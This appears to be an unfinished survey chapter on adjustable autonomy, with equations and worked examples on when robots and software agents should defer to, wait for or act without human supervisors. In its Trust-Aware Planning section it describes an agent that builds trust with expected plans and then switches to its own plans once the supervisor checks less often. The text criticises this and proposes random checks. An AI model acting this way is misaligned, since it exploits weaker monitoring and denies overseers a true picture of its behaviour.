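If one party keeps control throughout, the expected utility is the value of an answer at each moment, weighted by the probability that it comes then:

$$EU = \int_0^{\infty} f_e(t)\,\big[Q_e(t)-W(t)\big]\,dt$$

If the agent asks the human and takes control back at time $T$, the integral splits in two:

$$EU_{HA} = \int_0^{T} f_H(t)\,\big[Q_H(t)-W(t)\big]\,dt + P(\text{no answer by } T)\,\big[Q_A(T)-W(T)\big]$$

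The first term covers answers that arrive in time, and the second covers silence until $T$.

Postponing a meeting returns the cost of each further minute of waiting to what it was a time $v$ earlier. If the agent postpones at time $\Delta$, the total cost by a later time $t$ is $W(\Delta) + W(t-v) - W(\Delta-v) + \kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the cost of postponing. This helps only if the cost per minute rises as time passes, as it does when people start to gather in the meeting room. If every minute has the same cost, postponing adds $\kappa$ and saves nothing.

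Scerri and colleagues also found that when the harm from delay rises exponentially, gaining extra time is most useful if the chance of a response is moderate, because a user who rarely answers won't use the extra time and one who answers quickly doesn't need it. No strategy is best in every situation. In tests with randomly generated groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers, 70% of the best strategies transferred control more than once. When waiting did very little harm, it was usually best to hand the decision to the most capable decision-maker and leave it there. When waiting did a lot of harm, it was usually best to give that decision-maker a brief chance to respond and then take control back.

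### When a time limit helps

Suppose the inspection robot finds a box in its path and asks its supervisor what to do. The supervisor's decision is worth 10, the robot's own decision is worth 6, and waiting costs 0.1 a second. Response times are exponential with a mean of $m$ seconds, so the chance of an answer in the next second is the same however long the robot has waited. If the robot waits up to $T$ seconds and then decides by itself, the expected value is

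$$V(T)=\int_0^T \frac{1}{m}e^{-t/m}(10-0.1t)\,dt + e^{-T/m}(6-0.1T)$$

Differentiating with respect to $T$ gives

$$V'(T)=e^{-T/m}\left(\frac{4}{m}-0.1\right)$$

The bracket compares the expected gain and loss from waiting a moment longer. An answer would add 4 to the value and arrives at a rate of $1/m$ per second, while each second of waiting subtracts 0.1. Since $T$ doesn't appear in the bracket, the comparison stays the same throughout the wait. If the mean $m$ is under 40 seconds, every extension of the time limit raises the value, so the robot should wait as long as it takes. The robot should act at once if the mean is over 40 seconds, because any extension then lowers the value.

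Integrating shows how much is at stake:

$$V(T)=6+(4-0.1m)\left(1-e^{-T/m}\right)$$

With a mean response time of 30 seconds, waiting without a limit is worth 7, while giving up after a minute is worth 6.86. With a mean of 60 seconds, acting at once is worth 6 and waiting without a limit is worth 4. A time limit doesn't help in either case. Scerri and colleagues show more generally that if the penalty for delay doesn't accelerate and the chance of a response stays constant, an agent that was right to hand over a decision should not take it back.

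The answer changes if the supervisor may be away. Suppose the supervisor is equally likely to be present, with a mean response time of 10 seconds, or away, in which case no answer will come. After $t$ seconds of silence, the probability that the supervisor is present is

$$q(t)=\frac{\tfrac12 e^{-t/10}}{\tfrac12 e^{-t/10}+\tfrac12}=\frac{1}{1+e^{t/10}}$$

The robot now expects answers at a rate of $q(t)/10$ per second. Waiting is worthwhile as long as $4 \times q(t)/10 > 0.1$, or $q(t) > 1/4$. Since $q(t)$ falls to $1/4$ when $e^{t/10}=3$, the best time limit is $10\ln 3 \approx 11$ seconds.

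| Time limit | Value if the supervisor is present | Value if away | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (act at once) | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 11 seconds | 8.0 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| 30 seconds | 8.9 | 3.0 | 5.9 |
| 5 minutes | 9.0 | −24.0 | −7.5 |

A badly chosen time limit can be worse than not asking. For a supervisor who normally answers in ten seconds, a thirty-second limit does slightly worse on average than acting at once. The best limit also depends on how likely the supervisor was to be there when the robot asked. If that probability is 80%, the robot should wait up to about 25 seconds, and if it is 25% or less, the robot shouldn't wait at all.

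Comparing only the expected gain and loss from waiting one more second works here because an answer never becomes more likely as the silence continues. It would fail with a supervisor who always takes exactly 30 seconds to read and answer a question. The robot would give up at once because no answer can come in the first second, even though waiting is worth 7.

The robot may also be able to reduce the penalty for waiting. Suppose the mean response time is 60 seconds and the penalty is 0.1 a second because the robot is blocking an aisle. It should then act at once, which is worth 6. If it can pull into a side bay for a penalty of 1 and wait there at 0.02 a second, asking is worth $10-1-1.2=7.8$. Unlike postponing a meeting, pulling aside lowers the penalty for every later second, so it is worthwhile even when the penalty rises steadily.

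### What happened in the office

The first version of Friday learned from its user's past choices when to ask for a decision and what to do when it didn't ask. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely for an answer, while colleagues sat in the meeting room waiting for news. The designers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted on its own. This improved performance, but Friday made serious mistakes. When one question went unanswered for five minutes, it wrongly cancelled the research group's weekly meeting. It also volunteered an unwilling user for a presentation, wrongly cancelled a meeting with the division director, and postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

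No single time limit could suit all of Friday's questions. Users took about five minutes on average to answer at their workstations, an hour on a handheld device, and two days to decide whether to give a talk. If response times are exponentially distributed, 63% of answers from a workstation arrive within a five-minute limit, but only 8% of those from a handheld device do.

Scerri and colleagues replaced the learned rules with an MDP. Its state records who has control, whether an answer has come, the time and the user's location, among other things, and each meeting has 2,800 states. The agent's actions are to ask, wait, postpone or announce a decision. A fourth postponement has an infinite cost, which rules out another series of 50. The estimated values show why Friday needed different strategies:

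| Situation | Decide at once | Ask and wait for ever | Ask, then decide | Ask, postpone, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.1 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The losses from waiting for ever are enormous because the designers assumed that the harm from waiting rises exponentially, though nobody measured it. The other columns are more informative, and they show that asking adds a lot when the user is in the office but nothing when the user is away and many people are waiting.

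Ten people used the new system heavily from June to December 2000. It ran day and night and monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes by itself. According to Scerri and colleagues, it never repeated the four serious mistakes, and its remaining errors were mostly asking a few minutes too early. Some users began arriving early for meetings in case Friday decided they were late. The evidence is encouraging but informal, because no comparison group used another system at the same time and the designers were among the users.

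Users could also set limits that the planner had to follow. Some limits banned Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime, and others required it to ask before acting in certain situations. If the limits left no permitted action in a state, the planner treated that state as forbidden and avoided any action that might lead there.

The model treats every answer from the user as correct and plans for one decision at a time. Both assumptions matter for other supervisors. Scerri and colleagues point out that sending a person many questions lowers the chance of a prompt answer to any of them.

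### Disagreement and deadlines

In *RIAACT*, Schurr, Marecki and Tambe drop the assumption that the person is always right. They consider a commander who directs six fire engines in a simulated disaster. The commander sees the whole city but not each engine's surroundings, so the agents may have good reason to object to an order. However, the fires keep spreading while the agents and the commander argue.

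Their planner uses a time-dependent MDP, $\langle S,A,P,D,R\rangle$, where $S$, $A$ and $P$ are the usual states, actions and transition probabilities. $D$ gives a probability distribution for the duration of each transition, and the reward $R(s,a,s',t)$ depends on the time $t$ at which the action finishes. A policy $\pi(s,t)$ gives an action for every state at every moment before the deadline. RIAACT stores the value of each state as a continuous function of time. This avoids dividing time into steps, which may miss the right moment for a transfer if they are coarse and create too many states if they are fine.

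Each decision has seven possible states. Two states show who has control, the agents or the person. Four more show which of them has made a decision and whether the other agrees. In the last state, the task is finished. The available actions are to transfer control, make a decision, resolve a disagreement and carry out the decision.

In one example, the person takes about 3 seconds to decide, the agents take half a second, and resolving a disagreement takes 9 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 5. If the person has control and more than 3.6 seconds remain, the best policy is to let the person decide. With less time, control should pass to the agents, who make a poorer decision but make it in time. If the person objects to the agents' decision, the team should try to resolve the disagreement only if at least 14.8 seconds remain. (The paper gives the person's decision a higher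 reward when the agents disagree with it than when they agree. This looks like a slip, because resolving a disagreement would then lower the reward.)

Schurr and colleagues tested the policy with a simulated person who had already given an order that the agents objected to. The agents had 8.7 seconds before the fires became uncontrollable, and half of their objections were useful. Over 50 runs per setting, RIAACT saved more buildings than always accepting the order or always rejecting it. The advantage shrank as arguments over the order took longer. It was smallest, though still statistically significant, when arguments took 12 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 2. A small advantage is unsurprising in that setting, because an argument has only about a 5% chance of finishing within 8.7 seconds.

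*Improving adjustable autonomy strategies for time critical domains* (2009) describes a later version that allows actions to be interrupted at any moment, so a team could break off an argument that was taking too long.

Both versions depend on the agents recognising a bad order. In RIAACT, they object when they expect an order to lower the team's reward substantially. If the commander has a reason the agents don't know about, they will object to a good order and waste the seconds they were trying to save. A stop order in particular should take effect before any disagreement is resolved.

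### A supervisor who needs time to take over

In the models described so far, the person takes control as soon as the agent offers it, even if the decision comes later. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Cooperative Control and Adjustable Autonomy*, Mouaddib, Zilberstein and colleagues instead assume that a supervisor who has been doing something else must first catch up. Their mixed-initiative MDP adds a level of attention $i$, from 0 to $n$, to the ordinary state $s$. A level might represent how often the supervisor looks at the robot, such as once every five minutes. Attention can rise only one level at a time, and the supervisor can steer the robot only at level $n$. Control can return to the robot at any moment.

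Every action has two parts, $(x,y)$. While the robot has control, $x$ is one of its own actions and $y$ is a request for more attention, less attention or no change. While the supervisor has control, $x$ is one of the supervisor's actions, and $y$ either keeps attention at the top level or lowers it to any other. If $T$ describes the surroundings and $T_\ell$ describes attention, the best value is

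$$V(s,i)=\max_{(x,y)}\Big[R(s)-\text{Cost}(x,y,i)+\sum_{s',i'}T(s'\mid s,x)\,T_\ell(i'\mid i,y)\,V(s',i')\Big]$$

The transition $T_\ell$ is uncertain because the supervisor may be too busy to respond or may refuse. The cost term penalizes requests for attention, so the best policy makes them only where attention is likely to be useful. The robot also keeps working while the supervisor's attention rises, whereas Friday could only wait, postpone or decide.

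The main practical result is that the robot has to ask before it reaches the difficulty. Suppose the supervisor's attention starts at level 0 and the supervisor can steer at level 3. The inspection robot can make a request every 10 seconds, each request has a 50% chance of raising attention by one level, and attention never falls. Reaching level 3 takes six requests on average, or one minute, and the robot travels 30 metres in that time. If it starts asking 30 metres before a cluttered area, it has a 34% chance of arriving before the supervisor is ready. To be about 97% sure that the supervisor will be ready, it has to start asking 55 metres away. If the robot knows when the supervisor will be free, it may do better to plan its route around those times.

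Silence also has a different meaning when attention rises in stages. The supervisor in this example can't take over within 30 seconds, so the robot can't infer from 20 seconds without help whether help will come. It should look at the supervisor's current level of attention instead.

Mouaddib and colleagues illustrate the model with a robot that must take pictures at three places in a 7×7 grid, parts of which are hard to cross. They also tried it on a small Koala robot, which drove itself through open areas and asked an operator for help in cluttered ones. They publish no figures for time, errors or operator workload. *Mixed-Initiative Decision Theoretic Planning for Cooperative Control* (Mouaddib, Zilberstein and Beynier, 2009) presents an earlier version of the model and claims that experiments support it in situations where neither full autonomy nor constant human control is desirable.

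### Ten seconds to object

Few experiments have tested what a robot should do when a real person fails to answer. In *Plan or not* (2014), 19 students each spent 20 minutes helping a simulated humanoid robot search an office building for casualties. After every action, the robot beeped, listed the possible next actions and gave the person 10 seconds to choose one. For about half the participants, the robot had a planner. It highlighted its preferred action and carried it out if the person didn't respond in time. For the rest, the robot had no planner and kept waiting.

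The participants also had to solve visual puzzles, so they couldn't give the robot their full attention. One minute into the search, they learned which doors might be blocked, but the robot did not. This gave them a reason to overrule some of its choices.

Teams with the planning robot searched more rooms, and their human members did better on the puzzles and spent less time directing the robot. The robot without a planner did no better with a person's help than the planning robot did alone. *Plan or not* estimates from the time participants spent on the robot that one person could manage 2.3 planning robots, compared with 1.66 robots without a planner.

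These results support giving a robot a useful default for when its supervisor is busy, but they don't support a wait of 10 seconds over any other, because the experiment didn't vary the wait. The two robots differed both in whether they could plan and in what they did when the supervisor didn't answer. A wrong action did little harm, since a robot that pushed a blocked door lost only some time.

Participants let more actions pass without comment as the run went on, then intervened more again near the end. The study attributes the growing silence to people learning that the robot could do the task well. But some may just have been absorbed in a puzzle, and the count of silent periods can't distinguish the two explanations.

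The study also reports no significant loss of situation awareness, meaning participants' understanding of where the robot was and what it was doing. However, the published p-value of 0.67 doesn't match the test statistic beside it, which corresponds to about 0.08. The planning robot may well have reduced awareness, and the study had too few participants to detect this reliably.

### A drone that keeps searching while it asks

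Burks and colleagues first tested their search system, HARPS, with simulated helpers. At every step, its drone can move and also ask a question such as "Is the target north of the farm?", and it doesn't stop to wait for the answer. The drone loses 1 point for asking and earns 100 for catching the target.

Burks and colleagues then tested the system with 36 people, who could watch the landscape through seven cameras and mark places on a map. Each person took part in three searches of up to 15 minutes. In one they could only answer questions, in another they could only volunteer information, and in the third they could do both.

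| Form of help | Share of searches in which the drone caught the target |
|---|---|
| None (40 runs) | 47.5% |
| Answers only | 77.8% |
| Volunteered information only | 88.9% |
| Both | 97.2% |

(A table in the paper gives 45.5% for the drone alone, but only 47.5% is possible with 40 runs.)

Participants answered an average of 57% of the drone's questions. Some said it was hard to notice a question and respond in time, so a missing answer often meant only that the person had missed the question. Burks and colleagues found no clear relation between how many questions people answered and how quickly the drone caught the target. The drone took 188 seconds with one person who answered 31% of its questions and 168 seconds with another who answered 80%. It tended to catch the target sooner with more accurate participants, but accuracy explained only about a tenth of the variation.

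The large improvement over the drone alone comes partly from the cameras, which gave people information the drone didn't have, so we can't tell from it how much the timing of the questions contributed. The result still shows that an agent can benefit from a supervisor who misses nearly half its questions, provided the agent can keep working safely in the meantime. A robot that stopped for each answer would have lost much more time.

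People may also use their answers to steer the agent. One participant deliberately gave the drone false information to draw it away from a town where it kept searching, then helped it catch the target. The drone's model treats false answers as errors and doesn't account for the possibility that they are meant to direct it.

### When silence means consent

The robot in *Plan or not* carried out its own plan if the person did not object within 10 seconds. Such silence counts as consent only if the person would have objected to a bad plan.

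Let $w$ be the probability, before the robot announces its plan, that the plan is wrong. Let $v$ be the probability that the supervisor is watching, and $o$ the probability that a watching supervisor objects in time to a wrong plan. If the supervisor never objects to a good plan, then

$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{silence})=\frac{w(1-vo)}{1-wvo}$$

Suppose the inspection robot announces that it will close a valve. Closing the valve gains 10 if it is the right decision, there is a 20% chance that it is a mistake, and a watching supervisor catches 90% of mistakes.

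| Chance that the supervisor is watching | Chance of a mistake after silence | Value if a mistake costs 30 | Value if a mistake costs 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.4% | 9.0 | −2.4 |
| 50% | 12.1% | 5.2 | −51.6 |
| 0% | 20% | 2.0 | −92.0 |

If the penalty for a mistake is 30, silence from an attentive supervisor is good evidence that the robot may go ahead, but if the penalty is 500, the robot needs an explicit yes.

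A designer can make silence more informative by having the supervisor confirm seeing the plan, stating exactly when the robot will act, and making it easy to object. The beep and the list of alternatives in *Plan or not* served this purpose, though a beep doesn't show whether anybody heard it. Approval prompts with a time limit raise the same problem in software agents.

A robot may also have to act when the supervisor's silence doesn't mean consent. In the example with the 11-second limit, the robot stops waiting because it has become less likely that the supervisor is there. Acting is then the better choice, but the supervisor hasn't approved it. The robot should record the decision as its own, so that the supervisor knows to review it later.

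## How often the supervisor should be involved

The worked examples with time limits penalized the robot for waiting but included no penalty for using the supervisor's time. In practice, a supervisor with several agents has to divide their time among them, and a supervisor with only one agent usually has other work. A planner can treat supervision as a limited resource, like battery charge, and use it where it helps most.

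### How many agents one person can handle

Neglect time is how long an agent performs acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the supervisor needs to get it performing acceptably again, including the time to look at the situation and decide. Dividing one by the other gives an estimate of fan-out, the number of agents one person can handle:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1$$

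One supervisor can handle four agents if each has a neglect time of 30 seconds and an interaction time of 10 seconds. While one agent works alone for 30 seconds, the supervisor can spend 10 seconds on each of the other three and then return to the first.

That schedule keeps the supervisor busy every second, and it works only if the agents need help in turn. If they need it at random times, two will often need it at once, and one will have to wait. The supervisor may also take a few seconds to remember what each agent was doing. The table shows the average number of agents in each condition if both times are exponentially distributed and an agent stops while it waits. In the last column, switching between agents raises the average interaction time from 10 to 15 seconds.

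| Agents | Working alone | Waiting for attention | Working alone, with switching time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.12 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1.96 | 0.38 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 2.38 | 0.82 | 1.81 |
| 5 | 2.67 | 1.44 | 1.93 |

Under the perfect schedule, three of the four agents would work alone at any moment. When requests arrive at random, an average of only 2.4 do, and each request waits about 10 seconds for the supervisor. If the supervisor also needs time to switch between agents, a fifth agent adds almost nothing. *Plan or not* leaves this waiting out of its estimate of 2.3 robots per person too, because each participant had only one robot.

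Neglect time also depends on the surroundings. A robot might run for an hour in an empty corridor but need help within seconds in a crowded one. As with command intervals, the average can be misleading. If neglect times are exponentially distributed with a mean of 30 seconds, about one in twenty is shorter than 1.5 seconds.

### When the agent knows the timetable

A supervisor who has promised certain periods to other robots can tell an agent in advance when help will be available. Dahiya and Smith (2023), in *Optimal Robot Path Planning In a Collaborative Human-Robot Team*, use such a schedule to plan a robot's route through a city. Their map is a graph in which each edge $e$ joins two places and has two travel times, $\tau(e,0)$ without help and $\tau(e,1)$ with help, where $\tau(e,1)$ is never longer. The robot can have help on an edge only if the supervisor is available for the whole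 crossing. It can wait at each place for a limited time.

If the robot reaches place $i$ at time $t_i$, waits for $w_i$ and then travels in mode $m_i$ (0 for alone, 1 for with help), it reaches the next place at

$$t_{i+1} = t_i + w_i + \tau(e_i,m_i)$$

The planner chooses the places, waits and modes that bring the robot to its goal soonest. Here, leaving a place later can get the robot to the next one earlier, which standard route-finding methods assume never happens.

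For example, suppose the inspection robot is in a side bay, where it may wait for up to 60 seconds. A fire door is 10 seconds away, and the robot may wait there for up to 20 seconds. Beyond the door, the robot must cross a cluttered hall, which takes 100 seconds alone or 30 with the supervisor's help. The supervisor is free from second 60 to second 100. If the robot sets off at once, it reaches the door at second 10 and can't wait there long enough for help, so it crosses alone and arrives at second 110. If it stays in the bay for 50 seconds, it reaches the door just as the supervisor becomes free, crosses with help, and arrives at second 90.

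A planner could find this solution by considering every place at every second, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Dahiya and Smith's algorithm, Budget-A*, groups arrival times instead. Each node $(x,a,b)$ consists of a place $x$, the earliest arrival time $a$, and a budget $b$, which is how much the robot could delay that arrival by waiting earlier. In the example, (door, 10, 60) covers every arrival at the door from second 10 to second 70. Crossing alone then gives (far side, 110, 80). To cross with help, the robot must leave the door between seconds 60 and 70, which gives (far side, 90, 10). These two nodes cover 92 arrival times.

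The algorithm repeats three steps:

- It takes the node with the lowest sum of earliest arrival time and estimated time to the goal. The estimate assumes that the supervisor is always available, so it is never too high.
- For each neighbouring place, it creates one node for travelling alone and one for every unbroken block of arrival times with help.
- It discards a node if another node for the same place already covers all its arrival times.

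When a goal node reaches the front of the queue, the algorithm works backwards to decide where the robot should wait. The route is optimal because the algorithm takes nodes in order of time and discards an arrival time only if another node covers it.

Dahiya and Smith tested Budget-A* on street maps of Waterloo, Ontario, with 64, 100 or 225 places. For each map size, they generated 20 random combinations of speeds, waiting limits and timetables, and planned 100 trips with each. They also tested a greedy planner, which at each edge chooses whichever is faster, going alone now or waiting for help. Its trips were usually optimal or close to it, but in the worst cases they took up to twice as long as the optimal ones. Budget-A* generated about a tenth as many nodes as a search that treats every time step separately.

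Under the best plan, the robot sometimes declined available help. Because waiting was limited, it could instead travel slowly so that it reached a later edge, where help saved more time, when the supervisor was free. The model also assumes that the robot can cross every edge alone, so the supervisor's absence can only delay it.

### When availability is uncertain

A timetable is useful only if the supervisor usually keeps to it. If nobody appears at second 60, the robot that waited in the bay has to cross the hall alone and arrives at second 160. If the supervisor appears with probability $p$, the average arrival time after waiting is $160-70p$, which is earlier than 110 only if $p$ is above 5/7, or about 71%.

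Other models include this uncertainty from the start. *Optimizing Requests for Support in Context-Restricted Autonomy* (Vanhée, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2021) gives support a probability of being available and also limits the robot's autonomy. *Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models* (Costen and colleagues, 2022) treats the operator's behaviour as partly random when planning. *Multi-Robot Allocation of Assistance from a Shared Uncertain Operator* (Costen and colleagues, 2024) covers several robots that share such an operator, so helping one robot can leave another waiting.

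Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026), in *A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy*, object that the 2021 model of support requests doesn't let the plan affect how engaged and responsive the person is. They add an "interaction context" to the state. It records who has the initiative, how the other party is likely to respond, and whether the task is going normally or needs recovery. If the person's engagement is falling, the robot can wait, ask for confirmation or go ahead alone, and the planner compares how each choice would affect both the task and later engagement.

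A small calculation shows why this could matter. The inspection robot has a minor problem now, where help is worth 1, and will soon have a major one, where help is worth 10. The supervisor answers 80% of requests, but only 60% of those that closely follow another. Asking about the minor problem gains 0.8 on average but loses $(0.8 - 0.6) \times 10 = 2$ on the major one, so the robot should ask only about the major problem. A planner that assumes a fixed availability of 80% would ask both times.

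Shekhar and colleagues say that their model reduces to an ordinary MDP, which standard methods can solve, and produces behaviour that existing models cannot. The published version is an extended abstract that defers the proofs and experiments to a longer paper, so readers cannot yet check these claims. The abstract also covers only one person and one agent, and a designer would still have to find out how quickly real supervisors lose interest.

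### Trading effort against success

The right amount of help depends on how much the designer values the supervisor's time. *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) lets the designer see the choices before deciding. It combines models of the robot working alone, the robot under a person's control, and the person's attention. The person can take over only when attentive enough, as in the attention model of Mouaddib and colleagues.

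The designer describes the task in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "always stay out of the north aisle" and "eventually read every gauge". The planner looks for policies that are likely to meet the requirements and need little human effort. A policy is Pareto-efficient if no other policy does better on one of these two goals without doing worse on the other.

Fu and Topcu's example is a robot arm that moves objects from a table into a box. Alone, it succeeds with 85% of small objects and 50% of large ones. Under a person's control, the figures are 95% and 75%. With one object of each size and one attempt at each, the choices are:

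| The person moves | Chance that both succeed | Objects the person handles |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 42.5% | 0 |
| The small one | 47.5% | 1 |
| The large one | 63.8% | 1 |
| Both | 71.3% | 2 |

Helping with only the small object is inefficient, because the same effort does more for the large one. The other three choices are efficient, and the designer has to decide whether the last 7.5 percentage points are worth a second intervention.

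A common method subtracts a penalty for the supervisor's effort from the probability of success and picks the policy with the highest result. This can miss efficient policies. Suppose the probability of success is 40% with no help, 50% with one intervention and 90% with two, and the robot must commit to one of these policies. One intervention beats none only if the penalty per intervention is below 10 percentage points, and beats two only if the penalty is above 40, so no penalty selects it. Fu and Topcu instead use the Tchebychev method, which measures how far each policy falls short of the best possible value on each goal and minimises the largest weighted shortfall. If one intervention counts as much as 40 points of success, the largest shortfalls are 50 for no interventions, 40 for one and 80 for two, so the method picks one intervention.

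### Learning where supervision is unnecessary

These methods need to know in advance how well the robot does alone. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, by Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), instead has the robot learn from its supervisor's responses where it needs help. For every action in every state, it chooses one of four levels of autonomy:

- At level 0, the person performs the action.
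- At level 1, the robot asks for approval and acts only if it gets it.
- At level 2, the robot acts while the person watches and can take over.
- At level 3, the robot acts alone.

The robot estimates the probability of each response and uses it to predict what will happen. At levels 1 and 2, the probability of reaching state $s'$ is

$$\begin{aligned}\text{level 1:}\quad & \lambda_{\text{yes}}\,T(s'\mid s,a) + \lambda_{\text{no}}\,[s'=s]\\ \text{level 2:}\quad & \lambda_{\text{none}}\,T(s'\mid s,a) + \lambda_{\text{override}}\,T_H(s'\mid s,a)\end{aligned}$$

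Here $[s'=s]$ is 1 if nothing changes and 0 otherwise, and $T_H$ describes where the person takes the robot after an override. The planner adds the cost of human help to the cost of the action and chooses the permitted level with the lowest total cost. The robot must ask before trying a level it doesn't yet have permission for, which Basich and colleagues call gated exploration.

They prove that the robot eventually finds the cheapest level everywhere if it keeps visiting every situation, the supervisor's responses are consistent and settle into a stable pattern, and the supervisor would permit every level on the way there. In a simulated campus delivery task, the robot stopped asking for approval within 100 trips:

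| Share of actions | Trip 0 | Trip 25 | Trip 100 | Trip 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 (the person acts) | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
| Level 1 (the robot asks first) | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Level 2 (the person watches) | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Level 3 (the robot acts alone) | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |

The agent needed about 275 responses from the simulated supervisor to find the lowest-cost level in nearly all the situations it could still encounter on that route. With random routes, it needed about 375 to do the same across the whole campus. At one response every 30 seconds, 275 responses would take a little over two hours.

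A higher level can suit an absent supervisor less well than a lower one. Level 2 counts as more autonomous than level 1, but it needs the person throughout the action, while level 1 needs only an answer beforehand. But level 1 works only where the robot can safely wait for that answer. In a second simulation, a car had to pass an obstacle by driving into the oncoming lane. It could start out asking for approval before entering the lane, but not once it was there, because stopping to wait would be dangerous.

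Basich and colleagues define "competence" as the most efficient level of autonomy given how the supervisor responds, not as how good the robot is at the task. If a supervisor approves bad actions, the robot will learn to take them. If the robot can't distinguish push doors from pull doors, correct approvals will look random to it, and it may keep asking indefinitely. The level of autonomy it learns therefore reflects both the robot and its supervisor.

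### When trust reduces monitoring

A supervisor who trusts a robot will probably check it less, and the robot can account for this when it plans. *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Verma and colleagues, 2023) models a supervisor who monitors a job with probability $\omega(i)$, where $i$ is the current level of trust and $\omega$ falls as trust rises. While monitoring, the supervisor may stop an unexpected plan, and does so sooner if trust is low.

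For each job, the robot can follow the plan its supervisor expects, the plan that is most efficient according to its own model, or a compromise. It can also explain a plan until the supervisor agrees it is best, but explaining uses resources too. The best strategy is often to build trust with expected plans first and switch to more efficient ones later, when the supervisor is less likely to be watching.

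Suppose the plan the supervisor expects costs 10, the lowest-cost plan costs 6, and being stopped during the lowest-cost plan raises its total cost to 20. If the supervisor checks a fraction $\omega$ of jobs, trying the lowest-cost plan costs $6(1-\omega)+20\omega = 6+14\omega$ on average, which is below 10 when $\omega$ is below about 29%. The robot therefore follows the expected plan until the supervisor checks fewer than about 29% of jobs, and then switches to the lowest-cost plan.

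Zahedi and colleagues assume that the robot's own model of the task is correct. If it is, the unexpected plans are improvements and the supervisor saves time. But if the model leaves out something important, such as a person repairing the west gauge, the robot starts following its dangerous plans just when checks become rare. The robot's good record is also poor evidence of what it will do without checks, because the record was partly a result of them.

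In this example, the supervisor can remove the incentive by checking a random 30% of jobs, no matter how much they come to trust the robot. This takes up attention, but the robot can't lower its chance of being checked by behaving well for a while.

### Errors that come in clusters

If one error makes another more likely, a fixed rate of checking is wasteful, and the supervisor should check more often after an error and less often after a long time without one. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, by Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), builds this into a model of a person supervising an AI agent on a project.

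The model counts two kinds of incident. In a state incident, the agent gets the facts of its situation wrong, as when a coding agent reported that a login step was missing although it had already read the file containing it. In an action incident, it tries something it can't do, such as opening a file through a wrong path. In the simulated version, the rate of incidents of type $i$ at time $t$ is

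$$\lambda_i(t) = \mu_i + (1-e_t)\sum_{j}\sum_{t_k<t}\phi_{ij}(t-t_k)$$

where $\mu_i$ is a constant background rate and $t_k$ are the times of past incidents of type $j$. The function $\phi_{ij}$ shows how much such an incident raises the rate of type $i$, and it shrinks with time. Checking effort, $e_t$, lies between 0 and 1 and reduces only the part that comes from past incidents. This is a Hawkes process, a model that seismologists also use for aftershocks.

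Suppose one type of incident has a background rate of one an hour. Each incident raises the rate by two an hour, and this increase halves every 10 minutes. The chance of an incident in any 10 minutes is 15% if there have been none before, but 33% just after one. Half an hour later it has fallen to 18%. A checking effort of 0.5 lowers the 33% to 25%, but doesn't change the chance for an agent with no recent incidents.

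The person can either direct the work with the AI's assistance or let the AI work autonomously. While directing, the person chooses the actions and the checking effort. The person also controls $\nu_t$, the rate at which control changes hands. The aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[g(X_T)+\int_0^T\left(f(t,X_t)-C_t-\frac{\kappa}{2}\nu_t^2\right)dt-\frac{\eta}{2}[X]_T-\chi J_T\right]$$

Here $X_t$ is the quality of the project, $g$ is the reward for its final value, and $f$ is the reward for progress along the way. $C_t$ is the operating cost, including human work. The term in $\nu_t^2$ discourages a constant readiness to switch, and the term in $[X]_T$ penalises erratic quality. $J_T$ is the number of handovers, each with a penalty of $\chi$.

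Yan and colleagues tested whether past incidents help to predict new ones. They labelled errors in 163 coding-agent sessions across five software projects and tested on 78 of those sessions, which contained 52 incidents. Adding the incident history improved the log-likelihood of the incident times by 10.0, with a 90% interval from 3.0 to 17.6. This raises the likelihood by about 21% per incident, a useful but modest gain. History also improved failure prediction in a second set of agent records, which had 270 failures among 9,017 decisions.

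These results don't show that one error caused the next. A difficult task can produce several errors independently, in which case checking the first would not prevent the others. Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and the labels provisional. They also assume the effect of checking rather than measure it.

For the control problem, they trained a policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The policy received running counts of past incidents that faded at different speeds. Higher scores are better:

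| Policy | Score, starting with the AI in control | Score, starting with the person in control |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate optimum with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |
| Learned, with fading counts | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Learned, without fading counts | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| AI always in control | −98.1 | – |
| Person always in control | – | −96.0 |

When the human started in control, the policy without fading counts did worse than never delegating. Fading counts did not help two other learning algorithms that Yan and colleagues tried, so their benefit depends partly on the training method.

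The best amount of supervision also changed sharply with the assumptions. When the AI started in control, the person directed the work 0.9% of the time if incidents had half their normal influence on later ones, 46% if they had their normal influence and 74% if they had one and a half times as much. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 25% below normal to 25% above reduced the person's share from 76% to 14%. Anyone using this policy would need good estimates of both quantities, but the log data don't include the cost or effect of supervision.

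The supervisor in the model also learns of every incident immediately, but a person who checks in once an hour won't. Handovers take a random amount of time, so if the chosen rate gives an average delay of five minutes, there is a 37% chance that the person still doesn't have control after five minutes. Yan and colleagues therefore exclude emergencies, which need an immediate override.

### Four robots underground

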